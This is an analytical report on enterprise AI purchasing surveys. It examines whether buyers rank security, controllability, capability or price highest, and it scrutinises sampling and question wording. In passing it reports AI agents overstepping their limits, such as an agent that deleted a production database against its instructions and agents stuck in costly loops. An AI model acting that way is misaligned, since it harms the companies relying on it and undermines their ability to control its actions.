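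Menlo Ventures described changing vendors as "relatively easy, but increasingly rare". Showing that it is increasingly rare would take at least two surveys, and the report gives only one year's figure. "Relatively easy" looks too optimistic after VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, in which most companies that had replaced a production model needed weeks of extra work. If switching takes that much work, a buyer who is mildly unhappy with a vendor's security will probably put up with it. Marshall mentions lower prices as one reason companies swap models, but VentureBeat did not ask respondents for their reasons, so its survey can't add a third data point to Menlo's series.

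### Engineers and IT managers

The two surveys also reached different kinds of people. The 600 respondents in 2024 were IT decision-makers, whose job usually includes protecting the company's data. The 150 in 2025 were technical staff building AI applications, whom Menlo calls "builders". Builders at large companies often choose from models that the security department has already approved, while a start-up with 20 employees may not have a security department.

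Menlo does not say how many of the 150 worked at start-ups. If people at large companies still named security 46% of the time and people at start-ups named it 10% of the time, start-ups would have to make up two-thirds of the sample to bring the average down to 22%. That share seems high for a survey that Menlo presented as describing enterprises, so the number of start-ups probably can't explain the whole fall. The change from IT managers to engineers also affects the large companies in the sample, and could account for much of the rest.

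All else equal, the difference in company size between the surveys would probably have increased mentions of security. The 2024 survey included companies with as few as 50 employees, while the large companies in the 2025 survey had at least 5,000. Bigger companies tend to have more formal security reviews and more regulators to satisfy.

### Merged and renamed answers

In 2024, respondents could choose "performance", "expanded capabilities" or both. Between 42% and 83% chose at least one. The share would be 42% if everyone who chose capabilities also chose performance, and 83% (42 + 41) if nobody chose both. If the two choices were independent, it would be 66%, or 1 − (0.58 × 0.59).

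heise's article mentions only performance for 2025. If Menlo had merged the two options, the 61% should be compared with that unknown share from 2024, and the two would be identical if 22% of the 2024 respondents had chosen both options. The whole 19-point rise in performance could therefore be a result of the answer list. It is also possible that the 2025 chart had a separate option for capabilities that heise left out, in which case the rise would be real, at least among the people surveyed.

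Merging the capability options cannot explain why security fell, because people who can tick several boxes don't have to give up one to tick another. A limit on the number of reasons could explain part of the fall. The published figures suggest that respondents gave fewer reasons each in 2025, and a limit would mostly remove the reasons that people consider secondary. Measuring security as a share of all the reasons in the published figures allows for this. Its share fell from 27% in 2024 (46 out of 173) to 18% in 2025 (22 out of 119), a drop of about a third, compared with about half in the unadjusted figures.

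The name of the option also changed, from "security and safety considerations" to "security and compliance". (heise's English article is translated from German, so the chart's wording may have been slightly different.) With AI models, "safety" can refer to harmful answers or to an agent that oversteps its instructions. A buyer who switched models for either reason in 2024 could have ticked "security and safety" without thinking about data. In 2025, the same buyer would have had no obvious option, except possibly "performance".

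The loss of the word "safety" matters more than the 24-point drop when judging whether markets reward controllable AI. The 46% is the only one of these figures that could include much demand for restrained models, and it combines that demand with data protection in unknown proportions. The 22% probably includes very little of it. Developers can't use either figure, or a comparison of the two, to determine whether customers would switch to a model because it is easier to limit, correct or stop.

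The fall in security as a reason to switch is the better supported of the two changes. It is too large to be chance, and the different answer options explain only part of it. But most of the respondents who changed models in 2025 had only upgraded, and the respondents were engineers. Both facts would lower the number even if no buyer had become less strict about security. Some real change is still plausible. The Andreessen Horowitz surveys found that large companies were becoming more comfortable buying directly from AI developers over these years, and customers have no security reason to switch between vendors that all pass their security review.

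Menlo's investment in Anthropic does little to explain the change, because both results suit Anthropic. Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, so a survey in which security and safety come first is good publicity. It also sells some of the most capable and expensive models, and benefits from a finding that buyers care more about performance than price.

### Price at 1%, 26% and 44%

The 600 people in the 2024 survey also gave very different answers about price depending on the question. When Menlo Ventures asked what mattered in choosing a generative AI application, 30% named measurable value, 26% named a tool's ability to fit the context of their work, and 1% named price. When it asked about moving to a new model, 44% named price. When it asked why pilot projects had failed, implementation costs came up in 26% of cases.

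The low percentages in the application question suggest that each respondent gave one main answer. Price is many people's second or third concern, so few would name it in a question like that. A company can also compare two models by their price per token, whereas two applications for, say, legal research differ in so many ways that the price means little until the buyer knows what each one does. "Measurable value" also includes price, since return on investment compares what a tool brings in with what it costs.

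Menlo concluded from the 1% that "price isn't a major issue", but the failed pilots suggest that many buyers had not considered price early enough.

The question on failed pilots is also the closest Menlo came to measuring security as an entry requirement. Data privacy problems were a factor in 21% of failed pilots, compared with 18% for disappointing returns and 15% for technical problems such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A pilot that fails over data privacy may never lead to a purchase, so surveys of why companies switch would miss it. Menlo doesn't say how many failed pilots it counted, so the order of these causes is uncertain. But a fifth is a substantial share, and these buyers had already chosen a product and started testing it.

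The 2025 report contains slight evidence of the same kind of requirement. Menlo Ventures lists companies' reluctance to use services run by Chinese developers as one reason the share of open-weight models has stagnated.

### Later reports and "money follows capability"

Menlo's next report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), gave estimates of spending instead of reasons for switching. It drew on a November 2025 survey of 495 US decision-makers, all at companies already using AI tools. Its statements about what buyers want appear in a list of predictions for 2026. One was that people who use AI for demanding work such as coding "are actually quite price-insensitive and will pay more for performance".

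Tully and colleagues also predicted that explainability and governance would "go mainstream". They argued that as agents make more decisions, users will want to be able to explain and govern those decisions, and governments will ask for audit logs. This is the clearest statement in Menlo's reports that buyers will pay for controllability. Tully and colleagues offered no survey data to support it, and the company they named as an example, Goodfire, which makes tools for interpreting and steering models, is one of Menlo's investments.

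Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published on 3 November, summarizes its findings as "For now, money follows capability". The polling company Morning Consult carried out the survey between 8 and 26 September, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The survey covered about 400 US decision-makers who together control more than $4 billion in AI spending.

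The evidence for the claim is that leading AI developers received 69% of the money companies spent on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Menlo attributes this to "capability", but none of the report's six key findings is about buyers' stated reasons for choosing or leaving a model.

Some of the report's figures are survey answers and others come from Menlo's model of the market. One survey question asked where the money for additional AI spending came from. SaaStr, a site for founders of software companies, reports in *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) that new budgets supplied 55% and existing software budgets 22%. The report's spending total of $176.8 billion is a modelled estimate. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) points out that this total is an annualised run rate, meaning the amount companies would spend in a year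 at September's pace, rather than the amount they had spent by then.

The model's definitions also change from one report to the next. Menlo originally put 2024 generative AI spending at $13.8 billion. A year later, Tully and colleagues lowered that figure to $11.5 billion by excluding the cost of running models. The 2026 report gives $8.5 billion, which covers only deployment. Such revisions are normal for market estimates but would be unnecessary in a record of purchases.

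Even if the 69% is exact, capability is only one possible explanation for it. The leading developers also have the best-known names and large sales teams, and they have had years to collect the certificates that security departments ask for. Menlo's figures would look much the same if companies spent the most with the developers they trusted most. Some of the spending is also on finished products. Menlo estimates that the developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, and a company that buys one gets the developer's model with it, perhaps without comparing models.

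Shares of spending also favour expensive models. If a company sends half its tokens to one model and half to another that costs five times as much per token, the expensive model gets 83% of the money. The company might use the expensive model because it is better, or because it is the only one approved for customer data.

A small group of heavy spenders also has a large effect on the totals. THE Journal reports that average spending in the survey was 4.7 times the previous year's level, while median spending was 2.2 times. Surveys usually count each company's answer equally, but a spending total weights companies by how much they spend. Companies that limit AI to a few systems for security reasons will tend to spend little, so the most cautious buyers have the least influence on where the money appears to go.

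The 2026 report does contain one explanation closer to reliability. Menlo Ventures found that coding tools and chatbots made up 76% of the $77.3 billion market for AI applications, and attributed this partly to agents' ability to verify their results there. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so mistakes are easier to find in code than in a merger contract. If Menlo is right, companies deal with unreliable AI mainly by choosing work in which errors show up quickly. This would let them spend heavily on AI without demanding a more controllable model. The executives in Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 survey similarly managed risk by keeping AI away from customers.

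The report also mentions control as an advantage of open-weight models. According to 观察者网's summary, companies can train these models further to suit their business, cut costs and depend less on the leading developers. This gives companies control over the supplier relationship and what the model is good at, which is different from being able to stop an agent in the middle of a task.

The best recent source on the question Menlo stopped publishing is Menlo's own pollster, Morning Consult. Its report *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) ranks the criteria companies use to choose AI platforms. Accuracy and quality of outputs came first in every group of companies, and security and compliance came second. Total cost of ownership was eighth of 12 criteria at companies with 5,000 or more employees and last at those with 1,000 to 4,999. In Menlo's 2025 figures, price was ahead of security by 14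 points. Morning Consult asked about choosing a platform, while Menlo asked about changing models. If security mostly decides which products a company will consider, one would expect the order of price and security to reverse between those questions.

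## The VentureBeat monthly surveys on choosing platforms for AI agents

VentureBeat runs monthly surveys called VB Pulse, including one on how companies choose platforms for AI agents. Its list of reasons includes "control over agent execution" as an item separate from security and reliability. The published results from Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures have no such item, so VentureBeat comes closer to asking whether buyers want controllability. However, its results vary a lot from month to month.

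### Who answers

In June 2026, VentureBeat ran five surveys at the same time, with 573 qualified respondents in total. According to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, they covered agent orchestration, reliability testing, security, computing infrastructure and the business data that agents draw on. Orchestration means deciding which agent runs when, what it may access and what happens when a step fails. The questions about choosing a platform are in the orchestration survey, which had 101 respondents that month.

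Respondents are VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Plumb (2026) notes in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the July and August waves of the reliability survey reached separate groups. VentureBeat keeps only answers from people at organisations with at least 100 employees, which left 169 of the 221 people who answered the orchestration survey in August. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that 83 of those 169 make the final decision on AI purchases and 55 recommend or influence it. The other 31, almost a fifth, didn't report either role.

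VentureBeat is a trade publisher with no model to sell, so it has less at stake than a venture capital firm that owns part of a developer. But it benefits from newsworthy results, and it presented the June reports at its own conference. Its readers may also be unusual buyers, because someone who regularly reads about agents deleting databases is probably more likely than the average IT manager to pick "control" from a list.

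### One reason per respondent

*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports the purchasing factors from the July wave of the orchestration survey, which had 107 respondents.

| Factor in choosing a platform | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | 29% | 31 |
| Security and permissions | 17% | 18 |
| Production reliability | 15% | 16 |
| Control over agent execution | 15% | 16 |
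| Fit with a leading base model | 10% | 11 |
| Ease of development | 8% | 9 |
| Total cost of ownership | 4% | 4 |
| Latency and memory | 2% | 2 |

The article gives only percentages. The last column shows the only whole-number counts out of 107 that round to them. These counts add up to exactly 107, so each respondent almost certainly picked one factor, although the article describes buying decisions as based on a mix of several.

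Security, reliability and control together account for 50 of the 107 answers, or 47%. That total depends on how VentureBeat divided up the list, so it does not by itself show that nearly half of buyers put restrained AI first. The list has three options for a careful buyer and only one that is mainly about the quality of the model. If it had offered coding ability, reasoning and performance on long tasks separately, capability would probably have had a larger total.

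Only the 16 people who chose control over agent execution clearly had controllability in mind. With random sampling, the margin of error on their 15% would be 7 percentage points. The order of the three factors also means little, since security differs from the other two by only two people and the margin of error for a gap that size is about 11 points. Even flexibility's 12-point lead over security is slightly smaller than its margin of error of about 13 points.

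Only four respondents chose cost, much as price came to 1% when Menlo asked about choosing an application. Cost may still be a common second priority. Respondents rated their platforms 4.17 out of 5 overall, but 3.91 for ease of implementation and only 3.63 for value for money.

It is also unclear which purchase the answers describe. Plumb found that 85% of these companies ran two or more orchestration tools, and the median company ran three. A company might have chosen Microsoft's platform for its permission settings and OpenAI's for the model. Its engineer could reasonably give "flexibility" as the reason for having both, and the results would include neither original reason.

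VentureBeat also asked what companies were mainly trying to achieve with orchestration. The answers were reliable task completion (30%), managing work with many steps (27%), developer productivity (23%), operational stability (13%) and end-user experience (7%). These add up to 100%, and none is about keeping an agent within its limits, so either VentureBeat did not offer that answer or nobody chose it. Some buyers may want control over execution mostly because an agent that strays from its task doesn't finish it.

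### Control in the platform instead of the model

The July question was about platforms, so the answers cannot show that buyers prefer a more controllable model. A good platform can even make buyers care less about how restrained the model itself is.

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to issue refunds and can choose between two models. One asks a person before making any unusual refund. The other is more capable but doesn't ask. If the retailer's platform holds every refund above $200 until an employee approves it, the retailer can choose the platform for control and run the more capable model on it. But the platform's rule covers only what someone thought of in advance. It wouldn't stop an agent from sending the same customer twenty refunds of $190, so a model that noticed something odd and stopped would still be worth paying for.

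Rania Khalaf, chief AI officer at the software company WSO2, argues for putting the controls outside the model. In VentureBeat's *Claude's next enterprise battle is not models, it's the agent control plane*, Khalaf says that a filter on a model's replies can catch a false statement but not an agent stuck in an expensive loop. Khalaf also argues for hard limits on access, citing a case like the one at Replit, in which an agent deleted a production database against its instructions. WSO2 sells software for running agents, so it benefits if buyers agree. The argument for access limits is still sound, because an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however badly it misreads its instructions.

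The July answers about spending fit this view. Companies were investing most in monitoring and debugging agents (31%) and in enforcing security and permissions (30%), with tools for building workflows at 19%. These answers suggest that more companies are interested in monitoring and limiting agents than the 15% that chose a platform for control. They also resemble Zhang and Colby's finding that security chiefs were putting most of their extra money into separate tools.

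Model developers can still profit from this demand, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell agent platforms as well as models. A developer could earn more by improving its platform's approval steps and permission settings without making its model more restrained.

### Concerns about leaving control with a model provider

VentureBeat also asks what worries companies about agent platforms. In July, 37% of respondents named limits in security and permissions, 23% vendor lock-in, 22% limited visibility into what agents do and 16% inflexibility across models and tools. In August, inflexibility ranked first at 28% and lock-in fourth at 16%.

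VentureBeat seems to have asked the same question in July and August. Plumb describes the July answers as concerns about choosing platforms in general, but VentureBeat's *Agentic orchestration*, a summary of the full July report, says they are about control that sits with the provider. Marshall describes the August question as being about letting a model provider control orchestration, and VentureBeat described its winter question in nearly the same way. The answer "security and permission limits" therefore means that a provider's own settings may not let a company restrict its agents as it wants. That is close to controllability, but the answer also covers ordinary data protection, and the results don't separate the two.

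Marshall's article gives no August figure for security, but it can be estimated from the other numbers. Of the 169 respondents, 48 chose inflexibility and 27 chose lock-in, which leaves 94. In July, all but one respondent chose one of the four concerns listed above. If August was similar, security and visibility shared nearly all of the 94, and neither had more than 48, because inflexibility ranked first. That would put security between 25% and 28%, almost level with inflexibility. It could have been lower if VentureBeat added options to the list in August.

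The share of respondents who named security as their main worry probably fell by about ten points, less than it appeared to and within the margin of error for two samples of this size. The share who named inflexibility rose by 12 points, slightly more than its margin of error of about 10 points. Neither wave is a good enough basis for a developer's product plans. A developer that relied on the July results would have worked on permission settings, but if it had relied on the August results, it would have worked on support for rival models.

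### How much the results move between waves

The platforms respondents use have changed even more than their worries. The table shows five of the 2026 orchestration waves. The January sample size is the smallest that fits the published percentages. The June figures come from two short summaries: the reason is from AInauten's *Agentic orchestration*, and the platform is from AllMind's *Agentic orchestration*.

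| Wave | Respondents | Most common main platform | Most common reason for choosing a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 56 | Microsoft, 35.7% | Security and permissions, 39.3% |
| February | 70 | Microsoft, 38.6% | Security and permissions, 37.1% |
| June | 101 | Anthropic, 40% | The underlying model |
| July | 107 | Microsoft | Flexibility, 29% |
| August | 169 | OpenAI, 33% | Not in Marshall's article |

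Real changes in the market can't explain these swings. In July, 70% of respondents' companies used Microsoft's agent platform, but in August 18% did (31 of 168). Microsoft did not lose three-quarters of its customers in a month, so VentureBeat must have reached different kinds of companies or asked the question differently. The share of respondents who said that a quarter or fewer of their "agents" could do multi-step work on their own also fell, from 71% in June to at most 38% in July. Marshall warns that the August figures for vendors are a snapshot, not a trend, and that this wave leaned towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

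The reasons given for choosing a platform also depend on who is surveyed. Many of the June respondents ran their agents on Anthropic's platform, and people who choose a model developer's own platform often do so because they like the model. A month later, when Microsoft led, fit with a leading model accounted for only 10% of answers. Both results could be accurate for their own samples.

The share of respondents choosing security fell from 37% in February to 17% in July. That drop is larger than chance would normally produce, but it may be due to a longer list of answers. In February, 86% chose security, control or flexibility. If respondents could choose only one answer then, as in July, 14% chose something else, compared with 39% in July. Reliability alone accounted for 15% in July. VentureBeat may have added it after February, or few people may have chosen it in February.

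Based on the two winter waves, VentureBeat wrote that the market seemed to be moving "from optionality toward governance". Control over agent execution had risen from 17.9% to 22.9%, and flexibility had fallen from 35.7% to 25.7%. The samples were so small that these changes amounted to a rise from 10 people to 16 for control and a drop from 20 to 18 for flexibility. By July, flexibility ranked first.

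In each VentureBeat survey that asked, companies most often expected the control plane for their agents to be a hybrid of the model provider's tools and outside ones. The control plane is the layer that decides which agents exist, what each can access and who is responsible for them. About 35% expected a hybrid in the winter, 53% in July and 33% in August. The share expecting to leave control to a provider's managed service was 14% in July and 26% in August. Security and permission limits were the top worry about provider-held control in January, February and July. These are among the few results that held up in very different samples, so they deserve more trust. They are fairly good evidence that companies are reluctant to let one model provider control their agents, but much weaker evidence of how that reluctance ranks against capability or price.

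VentureBeat could draw firmer conclusions about trends by surveying the same people each month, because any change in the results would then come from people changing their answers. Weighting each month's responses to the same mix of company sizes and industries would also help, but it would not correct for who chooses to answer.

### Stopping an agent that overspends

Some of VentureBeat's questions are about the controls companies have in place, and the answers are harder to inflate than a statement of priorities. One is about runaway spending, which can happen when an agent repeats a failing step hundreds of times and the company pays for tokens on each attempt. In July, 30% of respondents relied on limits built into their platform, such as a budget cap, and 25% had built their own software to intercept a runaway agent. Another quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models. The remaining 21%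 could only look at the logs afterwards.

Plumb counts only that last group as unable to stop an agent in real time. But sending work to a cheaper model only lowers the cost of each repetition in a loop, without stopping it. The four shares add up to about 100%, so respondents seem to have named one method each. If the companies that relied on cheaper models had no other method, the share without a way to stop an agent could be as high as 46%.

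Either figure suggests that some buyers don't require the ability to stop an agent in real time, since companies without it are running agents. The published answers don't show whether their platforms lacked a budget cap or nobody had switched it on. Many of the systems are also less risky than the word "agent" suggests, and a company has little need for an emergency stop on a chatbot that answers one question at a time. In June, AllMind's summary put the share without real-time spending control at 27%, not significantly different from July.

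Shared credentials are another sign that companies leave available controls unused. In June, VentureBeat found that 69% of companies let at least some of their agents share credentials, so several agents log in with the same key. The company can't easily tell which agent did what, or cut one off without cutting off the others. Of the companies that allowed sharing, 47 of 74 had a security incident or a near miss, compared with 9 of 22 where every agent had its own identity. This doesn't establish that sharing causes incidents, because the 23-point gap is about as large as its margin of error, and companies with more agents may have both more sharing and more incidents.

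Part of the problem may be that some companies have no clear owner for AI governance. According to VentureBeat's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026), 43% of respondents in the first quarter said that a central team owned it, while 23% could not agree on who did. Vendor opacity was the biggest obstacle for 31%. This is a complaint about controllability, because a company can't correct an agent whose behaviour it can't see.

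### Letting agents change live systems

In the reliability survey, companies report whether they let agents change production systems, which customers and employees depend on, after automated checks but without human approval. Among companies that deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep requiring human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

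More of the August respondents had the final say over purchases, 53% compared with 44%. Plumb therefore looked at that group separately and found a similar fall, from 88% to 61%. Plumb concludes that a different mix of respondents can't fully explain the change, but the two samples can differ in more than people's roles. In the same month, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. It's unlikely that so many companies adopted a new tool in four weeks, so the August survey probably reached more OpenAI customers. The June survey had put the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes at two-thirds, between the two later figures, although it may have included companies without agents. Some companies may well have become more cautious over the summer, but these surveys can't show how many.

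Companies have good reasons for caution. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI systems before release said that in the past year at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. In June, about half reported such a failure, and only 5% said they fully trusted their automated evaluations.

Asked which single reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% of the August respondents chose human review of agents' work, the most common answer, and 26% chose tools for observing agents in production. Only 11% chose safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses when it should. Of the options Plumb lists, it is the most concerned with restraint, and it tied for last with the answer that the budget would not increase.

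Human review reduces a company's need for a restrained model, but it may also give the company a reason to buy one. If three employees spend their days approving an agent's changes, a model that reliably stayed within its limits could save most of their salaries, which may be far more than the difference in token prices. The developer would have to convince customers that its model needs less checking, which will be difficult while most of them have seen a system pass its tests and then fail.

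### Model swaps in September and October

The October figures on replacing a production model also come from the orchestration survey. The replacement took most companies weeks of extra work, and 45% had to rework the application or went back to the old model. According to Marshall, that share had not changed significantly since September.

Ben Kus of Box told Marshall that the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can call, affects results more than the choice among the leading models does. Box now tests models and harnesses together. This is one engineer's judgement, but if he is right, a company that is unhappy with how its agent behaves might get more from rewriting the harness than from switching to another developer's model. Developers would then gain less from making a more controllable model, because customers could fix much of the problem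 themselves.

Varun Talwar, co-founder of the start-up Tetrate, told an audience in October that some customers no longer care which model its software picks for each request, though Tetrate could not yet fully tell which model suits which task. He said customers try automatic selection with one team first and adopt it only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen, and he did not list restraint among their criteria.

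Marshall's article on the October wave does not include purchasing factors, so July is still the latest month with a full published list of shares. As of early December 2026, VentureBeat does not appear to have published results from a November wave.

### The rise in token cost

In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 23% of respondents in September named the cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August. The survey covered 102 people, including consultants who work for large organisations.

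The question was about where to run AI (for instance, on which cloud service), not which agent platform to buy, so the answers don't conflict with the 4% who chose total cost of ownership in July. Token cost is also only one part of the total cost, and the easiest to compare because providers publish their prices.

VentureBeat calls this rise the only statistically significant change from the month before, which is a reason for some doubt. With the usual test, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant even when nothing has changed, so a report that compares many answers each month will regularly include false positives. If the August sample was about the same size, the rise is also only slightly larger than its margin of error. A similar figure in the next wave or two would make the rise much more convincing.

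A real increase is plausible as AI bills grow, but few of these buyers can weigh the price against what they get for it. Only 10% of respondents had a finance-approved figure for the return on their AI infrastructure. The share without one was about the same among those planning to adopt another platform within a year (91%) as among those with no plans (89%). Of those who answered, 27% also could not say with confidence which of the models they run were open-weight.

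## Surveys by AI suppliers, consultancies and analyst firms

Google Cloud and the consulting firm EY survey far more people than VentureBeat does, so chance has less effect on their results. Security ranks first in many reports from AI suppliers and consultancies, but only a few of these reports are based on questions about what decides the choice of vendor. Some are based on questions about what worries executives about AI, and others on questions about what holds back its adoption. Journalists, and sometimes the sponsors themselves, treat all the answers as reasons for choosing a vendor.

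### Worries, barriers and reasons for choosing

A worry is an outcome an executive fears, such as a leak of customer data. A barrier delays or prevents a project, and a selection criterion makes a buyer prefer one vendor to another. An executive who thinks every AI system is equally likely to leak data can worry constantly about leaks and still have no reason to prefer one vendor. Some barriers, such as a company's disorganised records, have little to do with the vendor.

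EY (2025) asked about all three in a survey of 1,405 companies and got a different leading answer for each.

| What EY asked about | Leading answers | Where security came |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges of generative AI | Cybersecurity and data protection, 50% | Ahead of limited knowledge of suppliers (34%) and immature technology (30%) |
| Barriers to expanding trials of new technology | Complex integration, 48%; budget limits, 46% | Not in the top two |
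| Qualities sought in technology suppliers | Speed of deployment | Second |

The comparison is imperfect because only the first question was specifically about generative AI. Still, a journalist could have used this one survey to report that companies care most about security, integration or speed.

A survey for Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, is a clearer example of how poorly buyers' worries can predict what they buy. For *AI Adoption Skyrockets 282% as CIOs Enter the Era of Scale* (2025), the research company NewtonX surveyed 200 CIOs in 24 countries. Their greatest fear about AI was data security and privacy, yet AI implementation had risen 282% in a year. In Salesforce's previous survey, of 150 CIOs, 11% had fully implemented AI, so a 282% rise would bring the share to about 42%.

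Only 23% of the CIOs in the later survey were completely confident that they were investing in AI with built-in data governance. Even if all of them were among the 42% whose companies had fully implemented AI, nearly half of that 42% lacked this confidence. These CIOs bought AI despite any fear of a leak, though that fear may have made them more careful.

The CIOs' greatest fear, data security, also doesn't show which product they preferred. One CIO with that fear might choose the vendor with the strictest data terms, while another might remove customers' names from the data and buy the cheapest model.

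Salesforce treats 14% of IT budgets as a surprisingly low share for data security. That is debatable, since an IT budget also has to cover laptops, software licences and staff, and data security is only one part of security. Salesforce would also benefit if buyers saw the figure as low, because it sells AI with data governance built in.

### Google Cloud's question about model providers

Google Cloud's *The ROI of AI 2025* (2025) reports on an online survey of 3,466 senior leaders at companies with more than 100 employees and at least $10 million in revenue. National Research Group ran the survey between 18 April and 3 June 2025. The survey asked respondents to pick the three factors that were "MOST important to your company when considering LLM providers". Data privacy and security was the most common choice (37%), followed by integration with existing systems (28%) and cost (27%).

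Google published only these three results, so it is unclear where performance ranked. The list probably had at least ten options, judging by another question where the same leaders had to pick three. The published shares for that question add up to 281%, so nearly everyone must have picked three. If the same was true here, the unpublished options shared about 189 percentage points (281 − 92). None of them scored above 27%, so there must have been at least seven in addition to the three published.

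If respondents picked at random from a list of ten options, each option would get about 28%. Security's lead is too large to be chance in a sample this size, but integration and cost were chosen no more often than random picks from such a list would produce. Performance could have come a close fourth, or Google may have split it into several options, each with a smaller share.

In a passage published by the trade site APMdigest, Google interpreted the result as a sign that companies consider basic needs before "specific features or customization". This fits the idea that security is an entry requirement, but 63% of respondents left it out of their top three. They may have been indifferent to security or taken it for granted.

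The respondents also included finance and marketing chiefs, who may never have compared models themselves. Like Andreessen Horowitz's third survey, this one covers only companies already using AI.

Some of the 37% who chose "data privacy and security" may have been thinking about the model's own behavior as well as intruders. Google's report quotes Natalie Bowman, a managing director at Alaska Airlines, who describes the biggest security concern as bad actors getting access to data "or the LLM hallucinating or changing it". The option's name probably led most people to think of data protection, but Bowman's comment shows that at least some executives also see it as a security problem when a model alters records it was only supposed to read.

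Google then used this selection question as evidence about barriers, listing the result under "Key challenges to consider" in the report. In an article on AI in security, Google Cloud cites the 37% as evidence that security is "the single greatest hurdle to implementation". Google Cloud (2025) calls the same result a "concern" in an edition of the report for security professionals. But a company that chooses a provider for its security may not have faced any hurdle.

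The same leaders picked the three areas of investment they thought would do most to speed up AI adoption. Governing and managing AI risk came fifth of eight, with 33%, behind change management, better data, skilled staff, and tools and computing power. If security were the greatest hurdle, more companies would probably invest in overcoming that hurdle, though some may pay for this out of their ordinary security budgets.

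Google Cloud's *From tokenmaxxing to ROI* (2026), the next edition, has no question about choosing a provider. ("Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible.) It draws on a survey of 2,403 executives, 2,001 of whom answered a question about what had most enabled them to move AI from pilots to production. The top answer, improved security, compliance or regulatory readiness, was chosen by 46%, and the lowest of the ten published answers by 36%. These answers describe what helped projects succeed, much of which may have been work by the company's own staff. Google nonetheless adds that "unified enterprise platforms", which it sells, often meet these needs.

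### EY's ranking of technology suppliers

For *Security is the top attribute that businesses look for* (2026), EY surveyed 1,590 companies in 25 countries in November 2025 about what they look for in suppliers of information and communications technology, such as telecom operators, cloud companies and IT service firms. Security rose from second place to first. For a telecom operator, security mostly means protecting the network and the data that passes through it, so the result is only weak evidence about what buyers want from AI models, and it doesn't show whether they want restrained ones.

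Security ranked first overall and AI built into the supplier's service ranked second, but EY's announcement gives no percentages for these attributes, so the size of the gap is unknown. Companies in financial services, car making and manufacturing ranked AI first. This is surprising for financial services, where data regulation is strict, unless banks treat security as a minimum requirement.

Quinn went further than EY's announcement in *Vendor Security Now No. 1 Priority for Tech Buyers, Finds EY*, an article for the technology outlet DIGIT, writing that security "outranks cost and performance". The announcement mentions neither cost nor performance in its worldwide ranking. In the previous year's list, competitive pricing was fifth, and the top five had no item for technical performance. The closest was speed of deployment, meaning how quickly a supplier gets a system running.

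Cost also seems to matter more in some places than others. In Singapore, EY found that security came first and competitive pricing tied for second with the ability to supply a complete solution. But only 48 companies there took part, so the margin of error for a percentage near 50% would be 14 points.

EY's 2025 survey has better evidence that security affects what companies do with their suppliers. About 35% of companies planned to cut suppliers within a year. Of these, 63% wanted to limit security and compliance risks, 59% to save money and 59% to reduce complexity. But a company can reduce risk just by giving fewer suppliers access to its systems, so the 63% doesn't show that companies planned to keep the most secure suppliers.

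### KPMG's changing answers

Every quarter, KPMG, another accounting and consulting firm, surveys executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) found in June that data privacy and security was the most important factor in choosing a provider. Five months earlier, KPMG (2025) had reported that scalability and performance came first.

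| Published | What KPMG asked about | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Choosing an AI provider | Scalability and performance, 66%; technology and expertise, 61% |
| June 2025 | Choosing a generative AI (LLM) provider | Data privacy and security, 74%; technology and expertise, 57% |
| January 2026 | Requirements for AI agents | Speed of implementation, 83%; security, compliance and auditability, 75%; reliability, 69%; integration, 65% |

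The January 2025 survey also shows a difference between what leaders worry about and how they choose a provider. Of the 100 leaders surveyed, 71% expected data privacy and cybersecurity to be a challenge that year, second only to the quality of their own data, but security was not one of the two leading factors in choosing a provider.

By June, security had risen by at least 13 points, if it was on the January list. That is about the margin of error for two samples of around 100 people. KPMG did not publish the full list for either survey, so readers cannot tell whether it added or reworded the option.

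KPMG also reported in June that concern about data privacy had risen from 43% to 69% since the end of 2024. If concern and choice really rose together, that would support using one as a rough guide to the other, but KPMG's figures for the end of 2024 are inconsistent. In June it reported that 49% had been concerned about data quality that quarter, whereas in January it had reported that 85% expected data quality to be a challenge. The two figures probably come from different questions, and the wording can evidently change a result by more than 30 points.

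In the January 2026 survey, speed ranked ahead of security as a requirement for agents, even though 80% of leaders named cybersecurity as a barrier to their AI goals, more than named any other. KPMG's announcement, *AI at Scale* (2026), says that "beyond speed", security, compliance and auditability were "the most critical requirements", so a reader could easily miss that speed scored eight points higher. The announcement also reports 130 respondents, while its data tables add up to 305.

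Auditability, a company's ability to check afterwards what an agent did, is part of controllability. KPMG combined auditability with security and compliance, so its survey doesn't show how many leaders wanted auditability specifically.

One of KPMG's questions about limiting the risks of agents also concerns purchasing. The share of leaders planning to use agents from trusted providers was 23% at the end of 2024. In the surveys published from April 2025 to March 2026, it was 63%, 55%, 74%, 72% and 44%. Large companies don't change their purchasing policies that often. KPMG described the answer differently in the last survey, combining trusted providers with a ban on autonomous decisions in high-risk cases, but that should have made it more popular if anything. A single quarter's result from this series is therefore poor evidence of what buyers want.

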